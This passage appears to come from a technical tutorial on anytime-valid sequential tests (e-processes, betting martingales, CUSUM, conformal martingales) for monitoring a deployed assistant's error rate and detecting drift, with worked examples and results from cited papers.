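exp(λS_t − ψ(λ)V_t), with ψ(λ) = −ln(1 − λ) − λ.

S_t is the sum of X_i − p_i over the first t answers, and V_t is the sum of squared differences between each label and the average of the labels before it. Averaging over many values of λ removes the need to choose one. The unknown probabilities p_i appear only as a sum, so solving for that sum gives a lower bound on their running average, even if the error rate changed over time.

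This bound is slow when errors are rare. At a true error rate of 4%, it needs about 770 answers to exceed 2% even with the best λ, twice as many as the bet on 4%. Betting has less of an advantage when errors are common. In a simulation where about a quarter of predictions were wrong, Podkopaev and Ramdas found that betting bounds were generally tighter only for small samples. For an assistant with a fixed 2% limit, a mixture of constant bets can test the running average error rate without the bound's delay.

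Their experiments suggest that the monitor ignores harmless changes, as intended. For one, they built a classifier that gives a set of possible labels for each image and misses the right one at most 10% of the time. They then added fog to the images at three strengths, with a tolerance of 5 points. Only the thickest fog consistently set off the alarm. In a simulated drift, they made one class more common in steps every 200 observations, and the monitor consistently detected the harmful rise in the running average.

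### Results under unknown shift

Timans and colleagues tested the adaptive bettor on three data streams, running each experiment 50 times with an error-rate limit of 10% and a permitted false-alarm probability of 10%. The first stream mixed ordinary photographs with pictures of house numbers, which a detector had to flag as outliers. The share of outliers rose by 5 percentage points every 200 steps. The second used satellite images from 2013 to 2017 and a classifier trained on images up to 2012. The third used records of a ship's gas turbine as its compressor wore out. In the second and third streams, an error was a prediction set or interval that did not contain the true value.

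They compared the bettor with a simple rule that raises an alarm when the observed average error passes 10%, and with another e-process built from an exponential bound like the one above. These are the average delays, in steps after the true error rate passed 10%, with one observation per step:

| Stream | Observed average | Adaptive bettor | Exponential bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outliers | 408 | 563 | 807 |
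| Satellite images | 166 | 262 | 324 |
| Ship's turbine | 1,373 | 1,416 | 3,527 |

The observed average is quickest because it makes no allowance for chance. Timans and colleagues ran a separate test for each setting of the model's decision threshold, such as how unusual an image must look before the detector flags it. In the outlier experiment, the observed average exceeded the permitted false-alarm rate at 4% of these settings. When they computed it from only the latest 50 observations, its delay fell to 77 steps, but it exceeded the permitted rate at 71% of settings. With the same window, the bettor's delay was 349 steps, and it raised no false alarms at any setting.

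The bettor raised no false alarms in any of the experiments, although the design allowed them in one run out of ten. This suggests the guarantee is quite conservative on data like these. The guarantee covers each threshold setting separately, so it does not hold for an operator who keeps switching to whichever setting looks best. The delays are also a poor guide to delays for the assistant, because at a limit of 10% errors are much more common and evidence builds up faster.

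Taking ten observations per step instead of one cut the bettor's delay on the outlier stream from 563 steps to 441. But it also raised the number of labels used after the change from 563 to about 4,400, which matters to anyone who pays for labels.

### Choosing which answers to label

Suppose the assistant answers 10,000 queries a day and reviewers can still label only 400. If they draw the 400 at random, the sceptic bets on the labelled answers and ignores the rest. At a true error rate of 4%, the alarm still takes about 380 labels, which now means about 9,400 queries.

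The operator may hope to do better with an automatic judge, a second model that marks every answer right or wrong. Suppose the judge catches three quarters of the assistant's errors and also wrongly flags 200 right answers a day. If reviewers label a larger share of the flagged answers than of the others, the proportion of errors in their labels will overstate the assistant's error rate. For example, an assistant at exactly 2% makes 200 errors a day. The judge flags 150 of them along with the 200 right answers, for a total of 350 flagged answers. If reviewers label 200 flagged answers and 200 others, they find about 87 errors in 400 labels, or 22%.

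The operator can correct this by weighting each label by the number of answers it represents. A label from the flagged group represents 1.75 answers and one from the rest represents about 48, which brings the estimate back to 200 errors in 10,000. In general, if a random draw selects answer t for review with probability π_t, and R_t is 1 when it does and 0 otherwise, the operator replaces X_t with R_tX_t/π_t. This has the same expected value as X_t, so the sceptic's test stays valid. The operator must know π_t exactly and fix it before anyone sees the label. π_t must also be above zero for every answer, because otherwise errors in traffic that nobody reviews would never count.

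In *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing*, Gao, Hu and colleagues (2026) work out where human labels are most useful for estimating an average. They set the probability of human review proportional to the standard deviation of the human label given the judges' outputs, and estimate those standard deviations from earlier reviews. On Chatbot Arena, a collection of human preferences between model answers, their method needed about 870 human labels on average to produce an interval of width 0.10 for the quantity of interest, compared with about 1,100 for the best competing method.

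They assume nothing about the quality of the judges, but they assume that the queries, judgements and human labels are drawn independently from one fixed distribution. This assumption is reasonable for measuring a fixed model on steady traffic, but it fails when a deployed assistant gets worse. *CELEUS* (2026), which also combines e-processes with a few selected judgements, treats each sample's loss as fixed throughout the evaluation. The sceptic's weighted test doesn't need the traffic to stay the same.

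### Correcting an automatic judge

So far the judge has only helped to choose which answers people review. Its verdicts on the other 9,600 answers also carry information, and Csillag, Struchiner and Goedert (2025), in *Prediction-Powered E-Values*, show how to use them without trusting them. If J_t is the judge's verdict, 1 for wrong and 0 for right, their method amounts in this case to betting on

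G_t = J_t + (X_t − J_t) × R_t/π_t.

If nobody reviews an answer, G_t is the judge's verdict, J_t. If a reviewer checks it, G_t is J_t plus the difference between the reviewer's verdict and the judge's, X_t − J_t, multiplied by 1/π_t to account for similar answers that nobody checked. Averaged over the random draw, G_t equals J_t + (X_t − J_t), which is X_t, so the judge's mistakes cancel on average, however bad the judge is.

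G_t can be far below zero, which limits how much the sceptic can bet. If reviewers check 4% of answers and pass one that the judge had flagged, G_t is 1 − 25 = −24. The sceptic's wealth then stays nonnegative only if λ is at most about 0.042, far less than the bet of 1.02. Csillag and colleagues state that if the sceptic's factor for a labelled answer always lies between a and b, reviewers must check each answer with probability at least 1 − a/b. For the bet on a 4% error rate, this is 1 − 0.9796/2, or 51%. They therefore cap the bets when labels are scarce. With right-or-wrong labels, G_t can be negative only for answers that the judge has flagged, so the operator can review those often and the others rarely.

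How much this matters shows in the running example. At a true rate of 4%, the judge flags 500 answers a day, of which 300 are wrong, and misses 100 errors. With the best fixed bet for each design, the approximate delays are:

| How reviewers pick about 400 answers a day | Use of the judge's verdicts | Queries before the alarm | Labels before the alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% of all answers | none | 9,400 | 380 |
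| 4% of all answers | corrected by reviewers | 14,000 | 560 |
| 16% of flagged answers, 3.4% of others | corrected by reviewers | 4,400 | 175 |
| 51% of flagged answers, 1.5% of others | corrected by reviewers | 2,000 | 80 |

With purely random reviews, using this judge makes the alarm slower than ignoring it, because the sceptic occasionally loses a large part of her wealth to false flags and so has to keep her bets small. The third row follows Gao and colleagues' rule, which keeps the variance of an estimate low. Reviewing the flagged answers even more heavily works better for betting because it reduces the worst losses, and it brings the alarm forward from almost a full day to about five hours. *Optimal Labelling Designs for Sequential Decisions on Language Model Updates* (2026) similarly concludes that, for decisions on new model versions, more accurate judges reduce the number of labels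 needed and make the choice of prompts to label more important.

Zhang and colleagues apply the same kind of correction to the running average. At each step they take a small batch of answers with human labels and a larger batch without. Their estimate of the error rate at that step is

(average human label) + η × (judge's average on unlabelled answers − judge's average on labelled answers).

The bracket averages zero when both batches come from the same traffic, so the weight η affects only the noise. They put a lower confidence bound on the running average of these estimates, using the same exponential method as Podkopaev and Ramdas. They estimate the best η from the last 60 steps, and it is larger when the judge agrees more closely with people.

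In the paper's main language-model experiment, a small model answered questions from several public test sets. From step 200, these were mixed with questions chosen because a stronger model had failed them. Each step had one human label and 15 unlabelled answers. The true running error rate passed the permitted level at step 280. The monitor that used only human labels raised an alarm at about step 530, and the one that also used a judge did so at about step 500. The gain varied with the judge and the setting of η. With the weakest judge and η fixed at 1, the average alarm came at step 528, almost the same as with no judge. With GPT-4.1 and an adaptive η, it came at step 450, which cut the delay after step 280 by about a third. In an image experiment, the running error rate passed the permitted level at step 600, and the alarms came at about step 760 with a judge and step 800 without. A method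 that used no human labels never raised an alarm.

These gains are modest, and the conditions were favourable. The default false-alarm probability in the experiments was 25%, five times the assistant's, and the new questions were chosen to be hard. The correction also has a drawback when errors are rare, because an estimate with weight η can range from −η to 1 + η, and the bound has to allow for that wider range. Zhang and colleagues give an approximate formula for the delay that takes this into account. For the assistant, it gives a delay of about 770 labels without the judge. With the judge above and 24 unlabelled answers for each labelled one, the delay is about 1,030 labels at η = 1 and 730 at η = 0.57, the weight that minimises the variance.

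The guarantee holds even if the judge is inaccurate, but it depends on how the operator collects the data. At every step, the labelled and unlabelled answers must come from the same distribution, and at least one answer must have a human label. If reviewers put off the hardest answers until the end of the week, the labelled batch is too easy, and the correction makes the assistant look better than it is. The operator must choose η from earlier steps only, for the same reason that the sceptic must choose λ before seeing the label. The operator must also fix the largest permitted η in advance so that the range of the estimate is known. The human labels must be right, because the method does not correct them. *Who Drifted* (2026) studies judges that change over time. The correction remains valid for such a judge as long as the same version scores both batches at each step.

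When labels arrive only at some steps, Zhang and colleagues fill the gaps with a method that needs no labels but assumes something about how well a proxy for the error tracks the real error. An operator can avoid that assumption by making the steps long enough that each contains a label. GLIDE's *Monitors*, a guide to software for this kind of monitoring, gives weekly batches as an example. The guide's version of the bound defines S_t relative to past averages instead of the true error probabilities. With that definition, the exponential is not an e-process when the rate rises, although the alarm rule at the end of the guide is correct.

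## Detecting drift that begins after monitoring has started

The delays worked out so far assume an assistant that fails from its first day. More often, a model works well for weeks or months and then gets worse. A sceptic who has been betting since launch reacts slowly to such a change because she lost money on every good day and has to win it back before she can raise an alarm.

### How a good record delays the alarm

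Suppose she bets on 4% throughout. The logarithm of her wealth changes by −2.54 on a day with 8 errors and by +3.17 on a day with 16. Now let the assistant err at 2% for five days and at 4% from day 6, with exactly the average number of errors every day. After day 5 her log wealth is −12.7, so she has about three millionths of her initial unit left. Four bad days only bring her back to where she began. The fifth takes her to 24, and the alarm comes on day 10. If she had placed her first bet on day 6, it would have come that same day. (Real counts vary, so an actual alarm could easily come a day or more earlier or later.)

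Each additional good day delays the alarm by about 0.8 of a bad day. After 100 good days, it takes 81 bad days to trigger the alarm, and reviewers log about 1,300 errors in that time.

Timans and colleagues' adaptive bettor loses less on good days, but she can start betting late because she estimates the error rate from all the labels so far. If the assistant errs at 1% for 100 days and then at 4%, she bets nothing for the first 50 days at the higher rate.

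### Spreading the stake over start days

The remedy is to divide the initial unit among many bettors who start on different days. The bettor for day j receives 1/(j(j+1)), holds it as cash until day j, and from then on bets on 4% at every query. The stakes of 1/2, 1/6, 1/12 and so on add up to 1, because 1/(j(j+1)) equals 1/j − 1/(j+1) and everything after the first term cancels. The bettors who have not started by the end of day t together hold 1/(t+1), by the same cancellation.

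Let L_t be the factor by which day t multiplies a stake, 0.079 for a day with 8 errors and 23.9 for one with 16. If A_t is the combined wealth of the bettors who have started, then A₀ = 0 and

A_t = L_t × (A_{t−1} + 1/(t(t+1))).

| Day | Errors | Bettors who have started | Cash of the others | Total | Single sceptic since day 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 0.040 | 0.50 | 0.54 | 0.079 |
| 2 | 8 | 0.016 | 0.33 | 0.35 | 0.0062 |
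| 3 | 8 | 0.0079 | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.00049 |
| 4 | 8 | 0.0046 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.000039 |
| 5 | 8 | 0.0030 | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.0000031 |
| 6 | 16 | 0.64 | 0.14 | 0.78 | 0.000074 |
| 7 | 16 | 15.7 | 0.13 | 15.8 | 0.0018 |
| 8 | 16 | 375 | 0.11 | 375 | 0.042 |

The total passes 20 on day 8, two days before the single sceptic's wealth does. Most of the total belongs to the bettor for day 6, who started with 1/42 and multiplied it by 23.9 three times.

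The false-alarm limit is still 5%. To prove it, let M⁽ʲ⁾_t be the wealth at the end of day t of someone who starts with a full unit and begins betting on day j. It is 1 before day j and L_j × … × L_t from then on. If the null hypothesis is true, no day's bets are favourable, so the expected value of M⁽ʲ⁾_t, given everything up to day t − 1, is at most M⁽ʲ⁾_{t−1}. The total is M_t = Σ_j M⁽ʲ⁾_t/(j(j+1)), and therefore

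E[M_t | 𝓕_{t−1}] = Σ_j E[M⁽ʲ⁾_t | 𝓕_{t−1}]/(j(j+1)) ≤ Σ_j M⁽ʲ⁾_{t−1}/(j(j+1)) = M_{t−1}.

We can swap the sum and the expectation because no term is negative. So M is a test martingale that starts at 1, and by Ville's inequality the probability that it ever reaches 20 is at most 5%. Farran gives this proof for the same weights, but leaves the weight reserved for later start times out of the alarm figure, which can only make false alarms rarer.

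The advantage grows with the length of the good record:

| Good days before the change | Bad days until the alarm, single sceptic | Bad days until the alarm, mixture |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 5 | 5 | 3 |
| 30 | 25 | 4 |
| 100 | 81 | 4 |
| 365 | 293 | 5 |

The mixture is slower only if the assistant is failing from the start, or very nearly so.

The bettor for day j has to multiply her stake by 20 × j(j+1), so the delay grows with the logarithm of j. Weights that shrink more slowly reduce the delay a little. Liu, Prinster and Orabona (2026), in *Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times*, use weights that give the bettor for day 366 about 1/18,500 instead of 1/134,000, which would shorten the delay by a little over half a day. They also prove that some logarithmic growth is unavoidable. If the probability of ever raising a false alarm has to stay below a fixed level, every detector needs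 more evidence as time passes, even one that knows the distributions before and after the change.

Unlike the single sceptic's constant bet, the mixture does not test the running-average limit. The bettor for day 6 ignores the first five days, so her winnings are not evidence about the average since launch. An operator whose contract concerns that average has to keep the single sceptic and accept the delay.

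### Limiting how often false alarms come

Detectors that restart are much older than e-processes. The two best-known are CUSUM (short for "cumulative sum"), which Page published in 1954, and the Shiryaev–Roberts procedure of the 1960s. Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2022), in *E-detectors*, rebuilt both from e-processes. Every day a new bettor starts with a full unit of new money, where the mixture would give her a share of the original one. The Shiryaev–Roberts figure is the total wealth of all of these bettors, and the CUSUM figure is the wealth of the richest:

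S_t = L_t × (S_{t−1} + 1) and C_t = L_t × max(C_{t−1}, 1), both starting from 0.

In the running example, S is about 0.086 after five good days and would be the same after 365. The first bad day raises it to 26, and the second raises it to 640.

The new money changes what the threshold guarantees. If the assistant errs at exactly 2%, S grows by 1 a day on average, so it is not an e-process. Shin and colleagues call it an *e-detector*, a nonnegative process with E[S_τ] ≤ E[τ] for every stopping time τ when nothing has changed. Let N be the day on which S first reaches a threshold b. Then

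E[N] ≥ E[S_N] ≥ b,

so the average time to a false alarm, known as the *average run length*, is at least b days. (If there is a chance that S never reaches b, the average is infinite and the bound holds anyway.) A threshold of 20 guarantees an average of only 20 days. For one false alarm a year on average the operator sets it at 365, and the alarm in the example comes on day 7, the second bad day. It would also come on the second bad day after a year of good ones, when the mixture needs five. The unit matters here. If a new bettor started at every query, a threshold of 365 would guarantee only 365 queries, less than a day.

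At the same threshold, Shiryaev–Roberts never raises its alarm later than CUSUM, because it sums the same nonnegative terms from which CUSUM takes the largest. Shin and colleagues recommend it when the data before the change vary too much to calculate a sharper threshold for CUSUM. They tried their method on eight seasons of Cleveland Cavaliers basketball games, assuming only that no game would be decided by more than 80 points. With an average run length of at least 1,000 games, it signalled an improvement during the 2014–15 season, the team's first after LeBron James returned.

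A bound on the average run length allows a false alarm to be certain eventually and, by itself, also allows one to be likely early on. For example, a rule that tosses a coin to decide whether to raise an alarm on day 1 or day 729 has an average run length of 365 days. *Universality of e-detectors for ARL control* (Ramdas, 2026) shows that e-detectors exclude such rules. If nothing has changed, an e-detector with threshold b raises an alarm by day t with probability at most t/b. With a threshold of 365, the probability of a false alarm in the first 30 days is at most 8.2%.

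Bhattacharyya and Ramdas (2026), in *Optimal distribution-free sequential change detection with conformal martingales*, recommend controlling the probability of ever raising a false alarm when false alarms are unacceptable, and the average run length when an occasional one is tolerable. The assistant's operator has decided that an alarm will send every customer to human staff, which is disruptive enough to justify the 5% limit and the slower mixture. If an alarm only made an engineer read fifty recent answers and restart the monitor, detecting a late change three days sooner would be worth one wasted hour a year.

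An operator who knows when the deployment will end can limit the probability of a false alarm and still detect drift fairly quickly. For a deployment of 365 days, a Shiryaev–Roberts threshold of 7,300 limits the probability of a false alarm during the year to 365/7,300, or 5%. This is equivalent to starting a new e-process each day, giving each a weight of 1/365, and raising an alarm when their weighted sum reaches 20. The alarm then comes on the third bad day, regardless of when the drift begins.

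### Detecting change without an error limit

Conformal test martingales test exchangeability, so unlike all these bettors, they need neither labels nor a limit to bet against. They work in three steps.

First, a fixed formula gives each observation a *score* that measures how unusual it is. For a model that predicts a number, the score can be the distance between the prediction and the outcome. When labels are missing, it can be the model's uncertainty about its answer.

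Then the monitor ranks the new score among all the scores so far. The *conformal p-value* is the share of scores that are larger, with a random number to settle ties, including the new score's tie with itself. If the 200th score is the fourth largest, three are larger and the p-value falls at random between 3/200 and 4/200. When the data are exchangeable, the newest score is equally likely to take any of the 200 ranks. The p-value is therefore uniform between 0 and 1, and it is independent of the earlier p-values.

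In the last step, the *bet*, the bettor chooses a nonnegative payoff function before seeing the p-value. The function must average 1 over the interval from 0 to 1. For example, 1.5 − p is a bet that strange observations will become common. It multiplies her wealth by 1.48 at a p-value of 0.02 and by 0.6 at 0.9. She can change the function at every step, using earlier p-values. Her wealth is a test martingale in the filtration of the p-values, so its guarantees may not hold at stopping times that depend on the raw data.

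A bettor who uses the bet that suits the change has the same trouble with late changes as the sceptic. Bhattacharyya and Ramdas construct an example in which, after a long stable period, her detection delay is almost certain to be at least about 9% of that period. In a simulation with one fixed bet, starting a new martingale at every observation and combining them with weights that add up to 1 made detection up to about 350 times faster.

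Even with restarts, scores from after the change join the pool against which the monitor ranks new ones, so the new behaviour soon looks ordinary. Bhattacharyya and Ramdas show that this second problem is partly inherent in the task. A stream that changes after its tenth observation differs only in its first ten observations from one that followed the new distribution all along. No detector that works for all distributions and limits the probability of ever raising a false alarm is guaranteed to tell the two apart, however long it runs.

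The other option is to rank new scores against a fixed sample from before deployment, as Liu and colleagues do. That sample only estimates normal behaviour, so the method makes a small deduction from each bet to cover the error. With 1,000 reference scores and a 5% chance that the error is larger than allowed for, a bet gains on average only if the mean p-value differs from 0.5 by more than 0.043. An alarm threshold of 20 would normally limit the chance of a false alarm to 5%, but the added 5% risk from the reference sample raises that limit to 9.75%.

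Liu and colleagues combine the fixed sample with a new bettor at every step. They tested the method on photographs that became corrupted after up to 8,000 clean ones, using a classifier's uncertainty as the score. With 1,000 reference images and 8,000 clean images before the change, the median detection delay was 51 images, compared with 245 for an earlier method that used the same reference sample without restarts. The monitor needed no labels, but it can detect only changes that affect the score, so it would miss an assistant that gives wrong answers as confidently as right ones.

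### WATCH and harmless changes

In *WATCH*, Prinster, Han and colleagues (2025) try to avoid the alarms that a test of exchangeability raises for harmless changes in traffic. Their example is a model that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. If more young adults arrive at the hospital, the predictions may stay just as good, because the training data contained many young adults and their risk is low. The model could become unreliable if the patients were much older, or if a new microbe caused especially severe illness in children.

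WATCH runs two conformal martingales. One looks only at the inputs, such as the patients' ages. The main one scores the predictions against the outcomes, and at first it treats all earlier scores equally. Once the input martingale passes a set level, the main one starts to weight the earlier scores. If patients in their twenties have become three times as common, the scores of earlier patients in their twenties count three times as much. A small classifier, trained to tell new inputs from old ones, estimates these weights and keeps updating them. If the model is as accurate as before for each kind of patient, the weighted p-values remain uniform and the main martingale does not grow. The two martingales together suggest a diagnosis:

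| Input martingale | Main martingale | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|
| High | No alarm | The inputs changed mildly, and the weights allow for it |
| High | Alarm | The inputs changed too much for the weights to correct |
| Low | Alarm | The same inputs now lead to different outcomes |

The last row would also apply if a provider replaced the model behind the assistant, since the errors would change while the questions stayed the same.

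On medical spending data, Prinster and colleagues changed the mix of people after 500 test cases in a way that did not make the prediction intervals less reliable. The ordinary conformal martingale raised an alarm and WATCH did not. For harmful changes they compared it with Podkopaev and Ramdas's tests of the error rate on three datasets, with a 1% limit on ever raising a false alarm. The average delays were:

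| Dataset | WATCH | Ordinary conformal martingale | Test of the error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical spending | 116 | 115 | 537 |
| Bicycle hire | 190 | 192 | 603 |
| Superconductors | 173 | 170 | 803 |

The weights barely slow detection. The gap to the last column is large partly because the methods test different things. WATCH reacts to any change in the scores that the inputs do not explain, including an improvement. The gap also depends on the kind of guarantee. When the methods limited the average run length instead, WATCH took 102, 156 and 143 observations, and the fastest error-rate detector took 111, 154 and 193.

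WATCH's guarantee rests on stronger assumptions than the ordinary one. It holds only if the weights are exactly right, so an alarm can also mean that the classifier estimated them badly. It also requires that a new observation not depend on the order of the values before it, though it may depend on which values they were. Prinster and colleagues added this condition after the paper's first four versions had left it out. Without it, the p-values can each be uniform and still depend on one another. The hypothesis WATCH tests in practice satisfies the condition, so the correction doesn't affect the experiments. They used small networks on tables and images, and the paper leaves language models and agents to future work.

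### PITMonitor and local drift

PITMonitor is the method Farran uses to test whether a model's calibration stays the same. It ranks each new PIT among the earlier ones to get a p-value, then bets using a histogram of past p-values in 100 bins, so a new p-value that lands in a bin holding 3% of them gives an e-value of 3. It combines start times with the weights 1/(j(j+1)), as in the mixture above. Like the other conformal methods, it requires data with no dependence over time before the change. Forecasts for overlapping periods can break that assumption because, as *The Premise Is the Problem* (2026) notes, the monitored scores can inherit dependence from the forecast errors.

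Farran ran it on 10,000 artificial streams, each with 2,500 observations before the drift and 2,500 after. It raised a false alarm in 3.8% of them, within its 5% limit, and detected the drift in all the others. The average delay was 77 observations for a sudden change and 189 for a gradual one. In the third scenario, where the drift began in a small part of the input space and spread in three steps, the average delay was 1,919 observations. By then the drift had reached its last and widest stage.

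A change that affects few inputs shifts few PITs, so evidence builds up slowly while the changed PITs join the comparison pool. The mixture over start times doesn't help much, because all of PITMonitor's bettors share one histogram. Even a bettor that starts on the day of the change bets using thousands of p-values from before it. Farran warns that after a long stable period the signal may fade before any alarm, and suggests using fewer bins or resetting the histogram periodically.

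ADWIN, a widely used drift detector that compares recent data with older data, was faster than PITMonitor in all three scenarios, with delays of 27, 27 and 115 observations and false alarms in only 0.9% of streams. Its false-alarm rate is not guaranteed for a stream of unlimited length, so the 0.9% figure applies only to streams of 2,500 observations of this kind of data. Four of the other detectors, all at their default settings, raised false alarms in more than 90% of streams. ADWIN would have been the better choice for a short deployment on data like these. PITMonitor is easier to justify when monitoring has no end date and nobody can measure the false-alarm rate in advance.

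### When the change happened

The alarm comes when the evidence is strong enough, which is usually some time after the change. In the running example, the mixture raises its alarm on day 8 for a change on day 6. To estimate the day of the change, the operator can find the start day from which a bet of one full unit would have grown the most by day 8. The unit would have grown to about 1,070 from day 5, 13,600 from day 6, 570 from day 7 and 24 from day 8, so the estimate is day 6. This comparison ignores the mixture's stakes because they reflect only how the operator divided the money and carry no information about when the errors occurred.

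Random variation can easily shift such an estimate by a day, and the 5% limit on false alarms does not cover a statement like "the drift began on day 6". Methods for *post-detection inference* provide a separate error guarantee for such statements. *Post-detection inference for sequential changepoint localization* (2025) constructs a set of possible change times that contains the true one with a chosen probability, provided the alarm did not come before the change.

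PITMonitor estimates the change time as the point after which the p-values are least uniform. The estimate was off by an average of 1.2 observations for sudden changes and 6.8 for gradual ones, but by 1,839 for the drift that spread in steps. In that scenario, PITMonitor tends to find the largest step instead of the first. An operator who used its estimate to decide which past answers to recheck would skip most of those from the early stages of the drift.

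## Testing from session and daily totals

The bettors who start on different days needed only each day's error count, although they bet on single queries. This worked because they never change their bets during a day. If λ is constant and the day has n labelled answers, k of them wrong, the product of the day's factors is

(1 + λ(1 − ε))ᵏ × (1 − λε)ⁿ⁻ᵏ,

in whatever order the errors came. The operator gets the same figure by multiplying 400 factors from the query log or by putting two numbers from the daily log into the formula.

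The daily total therefore adds no evidence to a complete query log. The two logs give the same figure at midnight, so averaging them changes nothing, and multiplying them counts every label twice. An assistant with an error rate of exactly 2% makes 14 or more errors in a day about once a month. With 14 errors, each log gives 5.7, and the product of 33 would raise an alarm. At a 2% error rate, the product after one day averages about 3,200 instead of 1. The daily log is useful where the query log has gaps, for example because the operator deletes old conversations.

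The formula needs both counts, so a log that keeps only the error rate is not enough. An error rate of 4% multiplies the sceptic's wealth by 24 if it comes from 400 answers and by 1.5 if it comes from 50.

The final wealth from a mixture of constant bets also depends only on the counts. *Differentially Private E-Values* uses such a mixture, written as a single bet λ. At each step, λ is the average of the constant bets, weighted by the wealth each has accumulated so far. Although λ changes with every label, the final wealth does not depend on the order of the labels.

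### What a total leaves out

A sceptic with the query log can also bet more on some queries than on others. Suppose 40 of the day's 400 labelled questions are technical, and the assistant gets 11% of those wrong and 1% of the rest. It then averages 8 errors a day, exactly the limit. If the log records each question's type before its label arrives, the technical questions break the per-query limit, and a sceptic who bets only on them needs about one day to show it. A sceptic who sees only the totals cannot make a bet that gains in the long run.

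The time of day can matter in the same way. If the assistant errs on 5% of 100 evening answers and on 1% of the other 300, the total again averages 8 errors. A test that bets only on the evening answers raises the alarm after about two days.

Finer totals solve both problems. The sceptic applies the formula separately to each type of question or each hour, then multiplies the results. *Safe Sequential Testing and Effect Estimation in Stratified Count Data* (2023) develops tests for counts recorded separately for each subgroup, as they often are in epidemiology. With this method, the sceptic can also use data from one subgroup to choose bets in another, which helps when some subgroups are small.

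Daily totals also make detection somewhat slower. A sceptic who learns from the labels can change her bet or raise an alarm only at midnight. Her wealth may have passed 20 in the afternoon and fallen back by then.

Antonov, Pibernik and colleagues write in *Bet on Features* (2026) that coarser audits "are safe, but they can be blind". They study forecasts of quantiles, such as a stock level that should cover demand on 70% of days. An auditor tests whether demand stays within the forecast 70% of the time, given what they know beforehand. An auditor who knows about sales promotions tests a stricter claim than one who doesn't, because the 70% rate must then hold both on days with a promotion and on days without one.

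If the forecasts satisfy the stricter claim, they also satisfy the looser one, so the less informed auditor's false-alarm guarantee still holds. But if they satisfy only the looser claim, each of that auditor's bets multiplies wealth by 1 on average. The average logarithm of a factor is never more than the logarithm of its average, and the logarithm of 1 is 0, so the auditor's expected log wealth never rises above zero, whatever the bets.

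Their first experiment used a "sticky coin", a sequence with the right average in which each result tends to repeat the last. An auditor who bet only on the average usually reached the alarm threshold near the end of the 1,460 steps or not at all. An auditor who also used the previous result reached it quickly at most settings. They then audited Chronos-2, a general-purpose forecasting model, on sales from 1,115 Rossmann stores. Auditors who knew whether a promotion was running, or whether it was Saturday, rejected the model's calibration far more often than one who knew neither.

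An auditor can detect miscalibration from coarse information when the model is wrong on average. On simulated sales, another model, Moirai-2, was so badly calibrated that the auditor without any features rejected it at most of the quantile levels. Extra features can also slow an auditor down, and betting on only the most relevant one is sometimes faster than betting on all of them. In this set-up every auditor sees each outcome as it arrives, so the finding that coarse audits are safe does not extend to acting on a daily figure partway through the day.

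### Errors that come in clusters

Errors in one conversation often share a cause, such as a misread account number. Suppose that 2% of five-query sessions fail on every query and the rest have no errors. Overall, 2% of answers are wrong. The per-query bet on 4% multiplies the sceptic's wealth by 2⁵ = 32 in a failed session and by 0.902 in any other, so the expected factor per session is

0.02 × 32 + 0.98 × 0.902 = 1.52.

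One failed session among the first five takes her past 20, and the probability of that is already 9.6%. The probability that she ever reaches 20 is more than 40%.

Whether this alarm is false depends on the claim being tested. The alarm is correct for the per-query limit, because after one wrong answer in a session the next is certain to be wrong too. But it is false if the operator promised only that 2% of answers would be wrong, since that promise was kept. This promise corresponds to a *session limit*, which says that, given all earlier sessions, the expected number of errors in a session is at most 2% of the expected number of labelled answers.

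To test it, the sceptic bets once per session. If every session has five queries and Y is the share of wrong answers, her factor is 1 + λ(Y − ε). In the example, Y averages 2%, so the factor averages exactly 1. With λ = 5, it compares with five separate bets as follows:

| Wrong answers out of five | Five separate bets on 4% | One bet on the session, λ = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 1 | 1.84 | 1.90 |
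| 2 | 3.76 | 2.90 |
| 5 | 32 | 5.90 |

The columns are close unless a session has several errors. If the true rate is 4% and errors are independent, only 1.5% of sessions have two or more, and the session bet, which protects against clusters, needs only about 2% more answers to raise the alarm.

Detection is much slower when errors cluster within sessions. If 4% of sessions fail completely, the bet with λ = 5 loses money in the long run, because a failed session multiplies the sceptic's wealth by only 5.9 and every other session reduces it by 10%. The best bet is then λ = 1.02, as for single queries, and the alarm takes about 380 sessions, or 1,900 answers. If errors were independent, this smaller bet would need about 900 answers, compared with 380 for λ = 5. An operator who doesn't know how errors cluster can divide the money between the two bets.

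Zhao (2026) warns in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* that 2,000 dependent observations can contain far less information than 2,000 independent trials. In this example, the 1,900 answers contain as much information as 380 independent ones.

Recent work on regression also treats the cluster as the unit. *Anytime-Valid Inference in Linear Models with Clustered Outcomes* (2026) defines its e-processes over a sequence of clusters instead of rows of data. *Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments* (2026) does this for surveys in which each respondent judges several options. Researchers fit the usual regression and compute the usual cluster-robust standard error, but use a critical value that depends on the number of clusters. The method's validity guarantee is asymptotic, so it becomes accurate only as the number of clusters grows, whereas the bet on a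 session's errors is valid from the first session.

Days can be clusters too. Suppose the operator claims only that a day has at most 8 errors on average, given the days before. The formula for a day's product is not valid for this claim, because an occasional day with very many errors would make the product enormous. The sceptic can instead bet once a day with the factor 1 + μ(k − 8), where k is the day's number of errors and μ is at most 1/8, so that a day without errors cannot make her wealth negative. With μ = 0.12, a day with 16 errors multiplies her wealth by 1.96 instead of 24, and if every day has 16 errors, the alarm comes on day 5 instead of day 1.

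### Sessions of different lengths

As the earlier example of customers who leave after a wrong answer showed, a session's average share of wrong answers can exceed the limit although every answer meets it. This happens even if they ask at most two questions. The share is then 100% if the first answer is wrong and 50% if only the second is, so at an error rate of 2% it averages

0.02 × 1 + 0.98 × 0.02 × 0.5 = 2.98%.

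With λ = 1.02, a bet on this share gains 1% per session on average. A false alarm is then certain to occur, after eight to ten days on average.

Customers who keep asking until they get a right answer cause the opposite error. If they try at most twice and the assistant errs at 4%, twice the permitted rate, the average share of wrong answers per session is only 2.08%. A test of that share would have little power to detect the excess.

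The solution is to bet on the sum of X − ε over the session. If the session has L labelled answers and K errors, the factor is

1 + μ(K − εL).

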